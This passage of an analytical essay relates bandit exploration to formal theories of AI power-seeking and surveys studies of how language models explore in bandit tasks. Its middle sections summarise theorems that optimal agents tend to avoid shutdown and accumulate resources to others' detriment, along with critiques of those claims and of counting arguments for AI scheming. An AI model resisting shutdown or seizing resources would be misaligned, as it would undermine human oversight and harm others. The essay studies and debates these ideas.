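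A pull can increase power in this sense and still be a mistake. Suppose the sure arm gives a reward of 0.9 and γ is 0.5. Testing the unknown arm raises the expected value of the agent's later position from 1.8 to 1.9, but it lowers the expected reward from the pull itself by 0.4, so the agent should take the sure arm. Turner and colleagues found a similar mismatch with their own measure. In one of their environments, the action leading to the state with more POWER is optimal for only a third of reward functions.

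### True odds and believed odds

The proof shows that knowledge helps an agent get what it wants, but it does not establish whether gaining knowledge counts as gaining power. One could argue that it does not, because the agent can make the same sequences of pulls before and after learning, and has only become better at choosing among them.

Turner and colleagues themselves give a good reason to doubt this reply. In an appendix, they point out that some policy would have the reader buy a winning lottery ticket, but the reader hardly has the power to win. They therefore define a second version of POWER, which replaces the optimal policy for each goal with the best policy the agent knows about. In their example, an environment has five final states, and the agent can reach two of them only by finding one particular action among an astronomical number. With the same random rewards as before,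 an agent that knows nothing acts at random and has a POWER of 1/2. Its POWER rises to 3/4 once it can find the three easy states, and to 5/6 if it can find all five. They conclude that agents with limited abilities gain power as they learn.

The same calculation applies to the three unlabelled machines that dispense red, blue and green tokens. Suppose the agent has one pull, and its goal assigns each colour an independent random value between 0 and 1.

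| Machines the agent has identified | Average value it can get | POWER on the original definition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.500 | 0.750 |
| One | 0.646 | 0.750 |
| All three | 0.750 | 0.750 |

In the middle row, the agent can take the colour it has found or pick one of the other two machines at random. The last column is the same in every row because it shows what an agent could get if it already knew where everything was.

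The same disagreement also arises with another measure of power, *empowerment*, which is the largest amount of information that an agent's actions can convey about what it will observe later. Turner and colleagues criticise this measure for requiring an arbitrary time limit. For one pull of the three token machines, empowerment is about 1.58 bits if we calculate it from the machines' true contents, whether or not the agent has looked. If we calculate it from the agent's beliefs, it is 0 bits before the agent looks, because the agent expects the same mixture of colours from every machine, and about 1.58 bits afterwards.

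Power is therefore constant in a bandit if we calculate it from the true odds, but it tends to grow with learning if we calculate it from the agent's beliefs. Tarsney's version, where power is the range of lotteries an agent can bring about, uses the agent's beliefs. Both calculations are reasonable. The first measures what a well-informed player could do in the same situation, while the second measures what this player can deliberately bring about. In everyday speech, someone who learns the combination of a safe has gained the power to open it, even though they could always have pressed the right buttons by luck. So it is hard to deny that learning can be a gain in power in *some* sense.

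For a patient agent, though, even this gain is small. In the example with the sure 0.6, the agent's expected reward per pull is 0.5 + 0.3γ before the test and averages 0.8 after it. The difference is 0.3(1 − γ), which is 0.03 at γ = 0.9 and 0.003 at γ = 0.99. It is small because the agent can already plan, before the test, to try the arm and use the result. The same is true of any bandit with a finite number of arms, because a sufficiently patient agent can test every arm many times while losing only a tiny fraction of its total reward. Most of such an agent's power, even when measured from its beliefs, comes from its ability to learn, which it has before the first pull.

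### Whether anyone else loses

People worry about power-seeking in AI mainly because one agent's gain may be another's loss, which cannot happen in an ordinary bandit. Suppose two players use the same three token machines. If one finds the red machine, the other can still pull any machine at the same odds, and can learn from the discovery if it was watching.

If each machine held only one token, a player could use knowledge to deprive another player of the token they want. Suppose both players want red, and the second knows nothing about the machines. The second has a 1/3 chance of getting the red token if the first also picks at random, but no chance if the first knows where it is. This happens only because a pull empties the machine, so the problem is no longer a bandit.

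Turner and colleagues write that they do not yet formally understand if, when or why agents that seek POWER tend to disempower others. In a review of *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, John Wentworth attributed part of the difficulty to representing the whole world as a single, undivided state, which makes it hard to describe resources or several agents that compete for them. Turner agreed with the criticism.

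### When choices change the arms

Once an agent's choices can alter what is available later, even the original definition allows it to gain or lose power. Suppose there are two doors, and each locks behind the agent. One leads to a room with a single machine and the other to a room with four. Each machine pays a fixed amount between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, and the agent will play for a long time. Its average payoff per pull then depends on both the room and whether it can find out what the machines pay:

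| | Cannot learn the payoffs | Learns all the payoffs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One machine | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Four machines | 0.5 | 0.8 |

Extra machines and the information to tell them apart are together worth 0.3 per pull, but either is worth nothing without the other. An agent in a bandit can only learn, which moves it across the table. An agent outside the rooms can also choose the door with more machines, which moves it down the table, but it has a reason to do so only if it can learn. This is the strongest connection between information and power in these examples. It also suggests that exploration, though harmless in a bandit, may not be harmless in environments where an agent can use what it learns to acquire more options.

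Gaining information can also reduce an agent's options. Turner and colleagues argue that optimal policies will tend to avoid breaking a vase immediately, because a broken vase leaves fewer options. A robot that drops the vase to find out whether it is fragile loses those options if it breaks.

Their best-known result concerns a more drastic loss, being shut down. If shutdown is a single state the agent can never leave, and the agent maximizes only its long-run average reward, then avoiding shutdown is optimal for most reward functions. They conjecture that agents with γ close to 1 will tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of others.

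### Thorstad's criticism and Turner's later doubts

Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, argues that results like these give little support to predictions of catastrophe. Like Gallow, he distinguishes the claim that some things, such as money, would help with a wide range of goals from the claim that a wide range of agents would pursue them. The argument for catastrophe needs the still stronger claim that agents would pursue them far enough to permanently disempower humanity. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law.

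He applies the same distinction to POWER. An agent has more POWER when it is better able to achieve its goals, and he finds it unsurprising that an agent would want that. Whether this harms anyone else depends on its goals. This objection is particularly strong in a bandit. Even if we calculate power from the agent's beliefs and say that exploring increases it, exploring only makes the agent better able to choose among machines that anyone else could still use.

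Thorstad also objects to counting reward functions by rearranging them. He imagines an agent that can help an old lady, mug her, insult her or murder her. Under most rearrangements of the correct moral values, helping her is not the best option, but this is no reason to expect an agent with even moderate moral understanding to harm her. The five-armed bandit has the same structure of one option against several. Such a count predicts behaviour only if the rearranged reward functions are about as likely as the original, and designers do not choose reward functions at random. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They reply that it may be hard to find one that does not encourage harmful power-seeking, but the theorems do not show how hard it is.

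The counts also depend on how the modeller divides up the possibilities. Thorstad replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can move around in but never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the same theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it. He thinks a sophisticated agent would probably see these states as much the same and value them similarly. If so, the number of states is a poor guide to what such an agent would do. If the agent would prefer Dreamland, designers would have an easy way to make it harmless. The same problem arises in a bandit. If we replace the "down" lever with eight levers that all do the same thing and let their rewards vary separately, the best of the twelve levers is a "down" lever in two-thirds of the arrangements, up from one-fifth.

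In May 2023, Turner added a note to his essay *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, in which he calls it correct in its narrow technical claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment". His main complaint is that the essay gives a very unrealistic picture of what reward functions do in reinforcement learning. Turner and Tadepalli explain in a footnote to their paper that rewards change a network's parameters during training, and so affect how it will behave in new situations, but that this doesn't guarantee the trained network will try to maximise reward.

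This doubt does not affect the calculations for bandits, which hold for any agent that does maximise reward. It matters little for a simple program like the five-armed learner, which stores its rewards as estimates and picks the arm with the highest one. It matters much more for a neural network trained on bandit rewards. The network may have learned to explore for a while and then stop, to keep exploring after it has nothing left to gain, or to repeat a habit that happened to work in training, and we cannot tell which from its reward function alone.

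## How many goals favour exploring when it costs something

Observing an arm cannot lower an agent's expected utility if the agent gives up nothing to do it. In a bandit, though, an agent usually has to pull an arm to learn about it, so the number of goals that favour exploring depends on what the agent has to give up.

### Why the argument for free information fails

Suppose arm 1 always gives outcome x. Arm 2 gives either y every time or z every time, with equal probability. An agent with two pulls has six plans:

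| First pull | Second pull | Possible results |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Arm 1 | Arm 1 | x, x |
| Arm 1 | Arm 2 | x, y or x, z |
| Arm 2 | Arm 2 | y, y or z, z |
| Arm 2 | Arm 1 | y, x or z, x |
| Arm 2 | Arm 2 after y, arm 1 after z | y, y or z, x |
| Arm 2 | Arm 1 after y, arm 2 after z | y, x or z, z |

Starting with arm 2 rules out getting x twice, and starting with arm 1 rules out getting y twice. Tarsney's results for free information therefore do not apply, since they require the lotteries available after one first move to include all those available after the other.

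He also considers a looser ranking, in which one set of lotteries outranks another if it contains a *relabelled* copy of it, with some outcomes swapped throughout. This ranking is weakly convergent and can compare sets that have no outcomes in common, but here it doesn't rank either first move above the other. Starting with arm 1 makes it possible to get x twice for certain. Relabelling turns this into some other certain outcome, which no plan that starts with arm 2 can offer. Nor can the two plans that start with arm 1 contain a copy of the four that start with arm 2, because there are too few of them. We therefore have to count the goals that favour each first move.

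### A count for three outcomes

As an illustration, suppose the agent has N pulls in one small bandit and wants the highest total utility. Its goal assigns the outcomes x, y and z independent utilities, also written x, y and z, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Each outcome is equally likely to rank highest, in the middle or lowest, so there are three cases, each covering a third of goals.

- If x ranks highest, arm 2 can only give something worse. The agent would lose utility on the first pull and learn nothing that could change its later choices, so it never tries arm 2, however many pulls it has.
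- If x ranks lowest, the agent pulls arm 2 every time. It finds out whether the arm gives y or z, but has no use for the answer.
- If x is in the middle, the answer matters, because the agent will want to stay with arm 2 after one result and leave after the other.

Take the middle case with y above x and x above z. If arm 2 gives y, the agent stays and gains y − x on each of its N pulls, compared with always pulling arm 1. If arm 2 gives z, the agent loses x − z once and then switches to arm 1. The expected gain from trying arm 2 first is therefore

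½ [N(y − x) − (x − z)].

Waiting only reduces the number of pulls that could yield y, so if arm 2 is worth trying at all, the agent should try it first.

We can rescale the utilities so that z is 0 and y is 1. The agent then tries arm 2 if N(1 − x) is greater than x, which means that x must be below N/(N + 1). With uniform draws, the middle value is equally likely to fall anywhere between the other two, so a fraction N/(N + 1) of these goals favour trying arm 2. The same holds when z is the better outcome. Adding the third of goals that rank x lowest gives a total share of

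1/3 + N/(3(N + 1)).

With only one pull, half of all goals favour arm 2, because half of them rate the average of y and z above x. These agents are simply being greedy. The last column of the table gives the share of goals for which the agent accepts a lower expected payoff on the first pull in order to learn:

| Number of pulls | Tries arm 2 if rescaled x is below | Share trying arm 2 first | Share giving up immediate reward |
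| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 5/9 | 1/18 |
| 10 | 10/11 | 7/11 | 3/22 |
| No limit | 1 | 2/3 | 1/6 |

For example, an agent with a rescaled x of 0.7 chooses arm 1 if it has two pulls, because trying arm 2 would lower its expected total by 0.05. With three pulls, trying arm 2 would raise it by 0.1. If the agent instead plays forever and discounts by γ, the same formulas hold with 1/(1 − γ) in place of N, so the share at γ = 0.9 is again 7/11.

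Patience therefore makes costly exploration worthwhile for at most a sixth of goals in this bandit. That share would be larger if arm 2 had more possible outcomes. Suppose arm 2 always gives the same outcome, which is equally likely to be any of nine. A very patient agent would try it unless x ranked above all nine, which is true of only one goal in ten. Half of all goals would still favour arm 2 for a single pull, so the other 40 per cent would give up immediate reward to explore.

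The share of agents that try arm 2 first also depends on the odds they assign to its outcomes. In the three-outcome bandit with ten pulls, this share falls from 64 to 59 per cent if the agent thinks arm 2 has a 0.9 chance of giving y and a 0.1 chance of giving z. Agents that want y have more reason to try the arm, but those that want z have less, and the second effect is larger.

### Paying for a look

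The agent may also be able to learn about an arm without pulling it. Suppose it will choose once between the same two arms, but can first accept a loss to find out what arm 2 gives. *Modeling information acquisition* (2025) treats the loss from acquiring information in the usual way, measuring it in units of utility and subtracting it from the agent's payoff.

As in the earlier example with one sure arm, a free look strictly helps the third of goals that rank x in the middle and harms none. For those goals, the look is worth half the difference in utility between x and whichever of y and z is closer. With utilities rescaled so that the worst outcome is 0 and the best is 1, that is ½(1 − x) when x is above ½ and ½x when x is below. The look is worth most, ¼, when x is ½ and the agent would be indifferent between the arms without the look.

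At a price of c, the agent buys the look only if x lies between 2c and 1 − 2c. This is true of a fraction 1 − 4c of the goals in the middle group, so the share of all goals that favour buying is

(1 − 4c)/3.

The share falls from 33 per cent at no cost to 20 per cent when c is 0.1, and to zero when c reaches ¼.

This calculation gives every agent a penalty for exploring equal to the same fraction of the difference between its best and worst outcomes. If we leave the utilities as drawn and give every agent the same absolute penalty c, the share of agents that favour exploring is (1 − 4c)³/3, which is only about 7 per cent when c is 0.1. Many random agents care little about which outcome they get, so even a small fixed penalty can outweigh what they gain by exploring. The earlier count of pulls does not have this problem, because there the agent gives up outcomes to explore, so rescaling its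 utilities changes its losses and gains by the same factor.

### Gallow's model of random desires

Gallow models random goals more broadly. He imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, who desires each possible *world* (a way everything could turn out) to some degree. He calls her desires randomly sampled if they meet three main conditions. First, every world has the same expected desirability. Second, the distribution for each world is symmetric around that value, so her desire for a world is as likely to be above it by a given amount as below it by the same amount. Third, how much she desires one world gives no information about how much she desires another.

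Under these conditions, Gallow proves that, for any two acts, Sia is equally likely to prefer either one. With more than two acts, some can be more likely than others to be her favourite. Suppose she has one pull and three arms, one of which leads to a known world. Each of the other two has its own pair of possible worlds and is equally likely to lead to either. If her desires follow a normal distribution, she chooses the known arm about 37 per cent of the time and each uncertain arm about 32 per cent of the time. She chooses each uncertain arm less often because its value is an average of two random numbers, which is less often very high or very low, and an act usually needs a high value to beat two rivals.

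Gallow proves in general that, with normal draws, an act is more likely to be chosen if it leaves less to chance. His proof applies to what he calls "grand world" decisions, in which no world can result from more than one act. He also shows that in such a decision with n acts, the probability that Sia chooses any given act is at least 1/2ⁿ⁻¹, or 25 per cent when there are three.

The other bias is towards keeping later choices open. In Gallow's example, Sia sees a different prize each day and can either take it, which ends the game, or wait. She takes the first prize only if she desires it more than every later one, which happens one time in five if there are five prizes.

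In a bandit, these biases pull in opposite directions. Starting with arm 1 keeps a completely certain plan available, while starting with arm 2 lets the agent choose its second pull in the light of the first result. We can compare the two effects by giving each *sequence* of results its own independent utility. An agent might then like x followed by y but dislike getting y twice. If it starts with arm 1, the most it can expect is the larger of

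- the utility of x, x
- the average of the utilities of x, y and x, z.

If the agent starts with arm 2, it can expect the average of two maxima: the better of (y, y) and (y, x), and the better of (z, z) and (z, x). With uniform draws, starting with arm 2 is better for 331/630 of goals, or about 53 per cent.

We can remove the bias towards certainty by including in each world what arm 2 would have given, even if the agent never pulls it. Pulling arm 1 twice can then lead to either of two worlds, so all six plans leave the same amount to chance. The share of goals that favour starting with arm 2 rises to about 59 per cent. In this example, the bias towards later choices is slightly stronger than the bias towards certainty, which cancels most of its effect.

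Gallow suggests that cognitive enhancement may leave more to chance, because Sia cannot predict what she will choose once she is more intelligent. He takes this as some reason to think she is less likely to pursue it. The two-pull bandit weighs against that argument, since an agent that explores also cannot predict its second choice, yet slightly more than half of goals favour exploring. When a reader of his draft proposed a larger example involving technology and resources, Gallow replied that the same two biases would compete and that he had "no idea" which would be stronger.

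When the acts are whole plans, his result about pairs of acts implies that each of the six plans is as likely to beat any other as to lose to it. It does not imply that the two first moves are equally likely, because four of the plans start with arm 2 and only two start with arm 1.

### The missing theorem

No published theorem appears to give the share of goals for which exploration is worth its cost in bandit problems generally. The closest results are about somewhat different questions.

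Turner and colleagues prove their theorems for finite Markov decision processes and leave environments that the agent can only partly observe to future work. Applying the theorems to a bandit would mean treating the agent's beliefs as states. The theorems count goals by rearranging rewards among states, so many of the goals counted would reward an agent for holding a particular belief, whatever outcomes it obtained. The theorems also require parts of the environment to be similar in structure, and Turner and colleagues note that irregular randomness can make this requirement hard to satisfy.

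In his thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner proves that free information about the true reward function never has negative value on average. The reasoning is the same as for Good's theorem. Turner leaves open the question of when this information has little value, and his result does not cover information that isn't free.

*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) examines agents rewarded for things such as surprising observations or changes in their own beliefs. It compares policies by the evidence they can produce. One policy strictly dominates another if it can reproduce all the other's probabilities of observing different histories, but not the other way round. This comparison can show whether a reward for curiosity leads to thorough exploration, but not how many ordinary final goals would favour exploring.

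Tarsney comes closest to proposing such a count. He observes that if each outcome has an independent, uniformly distributed utility, one can calculate the probability of any particular choice, but he leaves those calculations to future research. He is most interested in cases where an agent has only a limited chance of gaining power and would lose a lot by failing. The three-outcome formula is a small calculation of this kind, applied to information instead of power.

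### Which goals to count

With two pulls, 56 per cent of goals favoured starting with arm 2 when we drew utilities for single results, 53 per cent when we drew them for sequences, and 59 per cent when we drew them for sequences together with the hidden contents of the arm. *Counting arguments in AI safety* illustrates this kind of disagreement with Bertrand's paradox, in which a probability depends on how we draw a random chord across a circle, and the word "random" doesn't specify how. For an equilateral triangle with its corners on the circle, the probability that the chord is longer than a side of the triangle is 1/3 if we choose the chord's endpoints at random, 1/2 if we choose a random point along a radius and draw the chord through it at right angles to the radius, and 1/4 if we choose the chord's midpoint at random within the circle.

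Tarsney proves that a similar problem remains even if no outcome is favoured in advance. Suppose an agent has two options. The first rules out one of three outcomes, chosen by the agent, and gives each of the others with probability 1/2. The second gives one outcome of the agent's choice with probability 3/5 and each of the others with probability 1/5. An agent that is easy to please, with utilities of 1, 1 and 0, expects 1 from the first option and 4/5 from the second. An agent that is hard to please, with utilities of 1, 0 and 0, expects 1/2 from the first and 3/5 from the second. If most random agents are of one type, most will prefer the option that type prefers. Tarsney concludes that no ranking of *every* possible pair of situations can be convergent in his sense.

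The same thing happens with the two arms. If nearly all agents are easy to please, few of those that rank x in the middle will risk losing it for something only slightly better, and the share of all agents that try arm 2 falls towards 1/3. If nearly all are hard to please, the share rises towards 2/3. This holds for any fixed number of pulls, so whether most goals favour trying arm 2 depends on the distribution even with ten pulls. Under any symmetric distribution where ties have probability zero, a third of goals never favour trying arm 2 and a third always do.

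Real preferences are often not symmetric in this way. Suppose x is a cup of tea, while y and z are two kinds of coffee. An agent that prefers one coffee to tea will probably prefer the other too, so the middle group shrinks. If the agent values both coffees equally, information about arm 2 is useless. Gallow's assumption that desires for different worlds are independent excludes such connections. He has defended his distribution as the most natural he could find and asked critics which one they would use instead.

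Others doubt that counting possible goals is informative at all. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) criticises the argument that AI systems are likely to scheme against people because many different goals would lead them to. A similar argument would predict that neural networks fail on new problems, since far more of the functions that fit the training examples fail elsewhere than generalise. Yet trained networks often generalise, because training does not pick evenly among the functions that fit. In the discussion of *Counting arguments in AI safety*, its author accepted that counts provide some evidence, but less of it the further they are from how people train the systems.

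Gallow and Tarsney make limited claims about designed agents. Gallow grants random desires only for the sake of argument, and only for systems built "without careful planning". He thinks it is fair to object that a system trained for a task is more likely to want to perform that task than to want any of countless other things. Tarsney says his own work gives no reason to think the goals of future AI agents will be anything close to random.

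The designer of a bandit agent usually knows its goal and doesn't need to draw one at random. Suppose a clinic will treat ten patients, one after another, and wants to cure as many as possible. A new drug either always works or never works, with equal probability. The clinic should try the new drug if the standard one cures 80 per cent of patients, because this raises the expected number of cures by 0.6, but not if the standard one cures 95 per cent, because the expected number would then fall by 0.225.

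Designers are likely to use a bandit algorithm when they think an untested option might be better than a familiar one, so their agents' goals are more often ones for which information is useful. Exploration may therefore be more common among designed bandit agents than among random ones, but that would reflect the problems people choose for them.

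## What reward-trained agents and language models do in bandit tasks

A neural network trained on bandit rewards may not behave like the theoretically optimal agent, since many strategies can earn the same reward. Researchers can count how often a network tries unfamiliar arms, but it is harder to find out why, because a single pull looks the same whether the network is seeking information, choosing at random or imitating a routine from its training data.

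### Training on reward alone

The usual way to train a network for bandits is *meta-reinforcement learning*. During training, the network plays many bandits with different odds and has to acquire a general way of learning. Its parameters stay fixed afterward, and it adapts to a new bandit only through its memory of recent pulls. The method dates back to at least 2016. *Modeling Human Exploration Through Resource-Rational Reinforcement Learning* (Binz and Schulz, 2022) used it to model how people explore.

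In *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, Rentschler and Roberts (2025) tested whether a network would explore without a training bonus for exploring. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2, a language model with 3 billion parameters, on three-armed bandits that pay 1 or 0. The model reads its recent pulls and their results, estimates the value of each arm and pulls the arm with the highest estimate. They expected exploration to emerge under three conditions: each bandit lasts long enough for information to be useful, the model can remember what it has seen, and training credits a pull with rewards that arrive later. They then removed these conditions one at a time.

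To vary the first condition, they replaced the bandit with a new one with probability 1/n after each pull, so each bandit lasted n pulls on average. In the table, random play scores 0 and an agent that knows the best arm scores 1.

| Average pulls per bandit | ε-greedy | Thompson sampling | Trained model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | 0.499 | 0.614 | 0.704 |
| 10 | 0.354 | 0.339 | 0.509 |
| 3 | 0.147 | 0.092 | 0.325 |
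| 1 | −0.083 | −0.066 | 0.043 |

Both comparison algorithms use randomness to explore. *ε-greedy* usually pulls the arm with the best record and otherwise picks at random. *Thompson sampling* draws a possible payoff for each arm from its current posterior distribution and pulls the arm with the highest draw.

The second condition, memory, depends on how many tokens (small pieces of text) the model can read at once. On bandits that lasted 30 pulls on average, the model scored 0.704 with 1,024 tokens, 0.792 with 256, 0.574 with 128, 0.547 with 64 and −0.052 with 32. Rentschler and Roberts conclude that exploration disappears if either repeated structure or memory is missing.

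The lowest scores are weaker evidence for this than they seem. When a bandit lasts for only one pull, nothing the agent has learned applies to the next bandit, so no agent can expect to score above 0. Thompson sampling also falls to about 0 in that row, although it still follows the same exploratory rule. An agent that cannot remember its results also cannot benefit from them, however much it explores. These scores show that learning no longer improved the score, but the model may still have been trying unfamiliar arms.

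### Exploration without credit for later rewards

To remove the third condition, Rentschler and Roberts trained the model to predict only the next reward. This training doesn't reward the model for gathering information, so they expected it to stop exploring. However, its performance on the bandit tasks hardly changed.

Rentschler and Roberts looked for an explanation by running the model many times on the same bandit, each time after a different history of random pulls. Its early choices varied widely between runs and became more uniform as results accumulated. Their explanation is that the model's estimates shift with the details of a long, complicated history. While there is little evidence about the arms, these shifts can change which arm has the highest estimate. Later, the real differences between the arms outweigh them. The choices therefore look random at first and become steadier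 with experience, much as under Thompson sampling, and they call the effect "pseudo-Thompson sampling". They note that they have no theoretical proof of this mechanism.

If this explanation is right, the model tries different arms because its estimates are unsteady, without valuing information. Its training target contains only the next reward. Exploration from unsteady estimates was not enough in a small grid world where reaching a goal takes several steps. The model scored 0.670 there when training credited later rewards and 0.408 when it did not.

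### Why total reward is an indirect measure

Rentschler and Roberts judged exploration mainly by total reward, reasoning that agents that explore are more likely to find good arms. But a greedy agent also learns from every pull and can earn just as much for a long time. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured both reward and exploration in *When Greedy Wins*. They trained Qwen 2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on bandits with five arms and noisy rewards. Before each pull, the model received each arm's pull count and average reward, then reasoned in writing and chose an arm.

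The table gives results for the 7-billion-parameter model over 64 bandits of 300 pulls each. The last column shows the share of bandits in which the agent never pulled the best arm again from pull 150 onwards.

| Policy | Average reward, first 50 pulls | Average reward, all 300 | Pulls of the best arm | Best arm abandoned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Greedy algorithm | 0.91 | 1.01 | 71.7% | 25.0% |
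| Upper confidence bound | 0.91 | 1.04 | 80.6% | 4.7% |
| Model before bandit training | 0.55 | 0.79 | 63.1% | 0% |
| Model trained on bandit rewards | 0.81 | 1.01 | 79.8% | 4.7% |
| Model rewarded for matching the upper confidence bound | 0.92 | 1.05 | 85.7% | 9.4% |
| Model trained on worked examples of the upper confidence bound | 0.92 | 1.05 | 81.3% | 6.2% |

Over the first 50 pulls, the greedy algorithm abandoned the best arm far more often than the upper confidence bound algorithm, but the two earned the same average reward, so an observer could not tell from the rewards alone which one explored.

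After training on runs of only 50 pulls, the models performed as well as standard algorithms, and they continued to do so over 300 pulls. Training also made them greedier: each trained model sometimes abandoned the best arm, which the untrained model never did. Chen and colleagues conclude that training encourages models to stop exploring too early.

That conclusion needs some caution because it rests on few cases. With 64 bandits, 4.7 per cent is three cases and 9.4 per cent is six. The model trained on bandit rewards abandoned the best arm exactly as often as the upper confidence bound algorithm did. An optimal agent that discounts the future can also abandon the better arm after bad luck, so abandoning it is not always a mistake.

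The untrained model did not explore well either. In its first 50 pulls, it chose the arm with the best record less than half the time. It kept returning to every arm, including arms it had already tested thoroughly, and earned about a fifth less per pull than the model trained on bandit rewards. An agent that gathered information to increase its reward would have stopped testing most of those arms.

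### What the trained models learned

The model that Chen and colleagues rewarded for matching the upper confidence bound learned a slightly different rule. The standard rule adds this bonus to an arm's average reward:

C × √(log t / N),

where t is the total number of pulls so far, N is the number of pulls of that arm, and C is a constant, here 0.5. In 98 per cent of its written reasoning, the model instead used

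C × √(log(N + 1) / N).

The standard rule increases a neglected arm's bonus as the agent pulls other arms, while the learned rule keeps it constant. Suppose one of two arms paid 0.1 on its only pull and the other keeps averaging 0.9. Under the standard rule, the first arm's bonus is 0.76 after ten total pulls and 0.96 after forty, which is large enough for the agent to return to it. Under the learned rule, the bonus stays at 0.42, so the agent never pulls that arm again.

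An agent that values information can still abandon an arm for good. The Gittins index of an arm does not grow while the arm is neglected, yet an agent that follows the index maximises discounted reward. Chen and colleagues treat the same property as a flaw in the learned rule. That rule only crudely approximates the index, since it has no term for the agent's patience, and the model often made mistakes when calculating the rule's values.

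Reward training does not always produce even this much. The 3-billion-parameter model failed to improve when Chen and colleagues trained it on a reward based on regret, but it did improve when they rewarded it for matching the upper confidence bound. Outside bandits, *Look Before You Leap* (2026) measured how much of a simulated environment a language model discovers when it explores freely without a task. Training Qwen3-4B on task rewards cut its coverage from 28.5 to 18.8 per cent.

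### A bandit in which exploring is free

Lidayan and colleagues also found that reward training can reduce exploration. They trained a recurrent network on a bandit with two arms and ten pulls. One arm paid 1 with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1, and the network was not told which was which. When the payoffs were its only reward, the network at first tried too many arms and gradually learned to try fewer.

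They then added an extra reward to speed up training, based on how many times the agent had pulled the first arm that paid out. In one version, the extra reward at each step was γ times the new count, minus the old count. Lidayan and colleagues prove that extra rewards of this form cancel out over a whole run, apart from a constant, so they cannot change which policy is best. The network learned faster and still reached the optimal policy.

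In the other version, the count itself was the extra reward, and the network exploited too much. An arm that succeeds on the first pull still has a 10 per cent chance of being the worse arm. Each later success on that arm multiplies the odds that it is the better one by 9, and each failure divides them by 9. After one success and two failures, the other arm is therefore the better one with probability 0.9. The agent should then switch, but the extra reward gave it a reason to stay.

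However, this bandit cannot show whether an agent would give up immediate reward for information. Its two success rates add up to 1, and Bradt and colleagues proved that greedy play is optimal in any such bandit. The trained network did not need to make that trade, so its success is not evidence that it would do so elsewhere.

### Gathering evidence and using it

Language models can also play such games from written instructions, without being trained on them. Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, designed a game that separates collecting evidence (*sampling*) from drawing the right conclusion (*inference*). One of four buttons lights up red 90 per cent of the time and green otherwise, while the other three are equally likely to show either colour. The player presses one button per round for 2 to 15 rounds, then guesses which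 button favours red. Up to three buttons may be unavailable in each round.

Only the final guess determines whether the player wins. Button presses and red lights earn no reward, so the player gives up nothing by sampling one button instead of another. Reluctance to give up reward for information therefore cannot explain bad sampling.

Forty-six people completed 100 games each and won about 61 per cent of them, compared with 67.8 per cent for an optimal player and 25 per cent for random guessing. The best language model, GPT-5 mini, did about as well as people. To find out why players did worse than the optimal player, Guiomar and colleagues gave each player's samples to an ideal guesser. The gap between the optimal player and the guesser is the *sampling loss*, and the gap between the guesser and the player is the *inference loss*.

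People lost 1.5 percentage points through sampling and 5.8 through inference. Models that reasoned at length lost more through sampling than through inference, averaging 5.1 and 2.9 points. In the eight models tested both with and without extended reasoning, the extended reasoning reduced inference loss by 10.9 points but sampling loss by only 3.0. Every language model had a higher sampling loss than people, and the difference was statistically significant in all but one case.

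Too little reasoning does not seem to explain the gap, since the open model gpt-oss-20b, at its high reasoning setting, wrote about 8,000 to 12,000 tokens when choosing what to sample and only 2,000 to 5,000 when making its final guess. Training on human choices from psychology experiments did not help either. Centaur, a family of models trained this way, performed near chance.

Good sampling in this game is not evidence that a player values information, because a player that merely liked red lights would sample in the same way. With these odds, the best way to sample is to press the available button that is most likely to be the biased one, which is also the button most likely to show red. If a first press shows red, the probability that this button is biased rises from 25 to 37.5 per cent, so the player should press it again. If it shows green, the probability falls to 6.25 per cent, so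 the player should try another.

### How the names of the arms change exploration

Unlike a standard bandit algorithm, a language model takes the arms' names as input. In *Semantic Bandits*, Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026) gave three models a bandit whose three arms always paid 75, 50 and 25 respectively, so one pull of each arm revealed all the payoffs. In one version, the arms had random names such as "f4tjo5". In another, they were called "Highest", "Intermediate" and "Lowest", either correctly or with the top and bottom names swapped.

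The table shows regret as a share of the maximum, so 0 means always choosing the best arm and 1 means always choosing the worst. These results are for the version that openly described the task as a bandit, with ten runs per condition.

| Model | Random names | Correct ranks | Swapped ranks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.79 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.79 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.27 |

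An agent that tried each arm once and then kept pulling the best one would have a regret of 0.15 over ten pulls. When the arms had random names, two of the models came close to this. When the arms were named by rank but the ranks were swapped, Qwen and OLMo mostly kept choosing "Highest", which was the worst arm. In a version of the same bandit framed as recommending clothes, OLMo's regret was 1.00 with swapped ranks. Gemini was less affected by misleading ranks, but its regret rose to 0.56 when the names drew on its knowledge of clothing.

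Austin and colleagues count any influence of the names as a departure from reward-driven choice. That is too strict from a Bayesian point of view, because a person who saw a machine labelled "Highest" would also have some reason to expect it to pay the most. An agent that held this prior strongly enough would never test the other machines. The models' mistake may be trusting the labels too much rather than failing to value information.

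The models tried more arms when Austin and colleagues subtracted 100 from every reward, leaving rewards of −25, −50 and −75. The subtraction does not change the differences between the arms, so it should not affect an agent that knows nothing about the scale of the rewards. But an agent that expects rewards to be around zero or higher could take a loss as a sign that another arm is better. Austin and colleagues suspect that language models learn such expectations from the rewards that appear in their training texts.

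### Three explanations of apparent exploration

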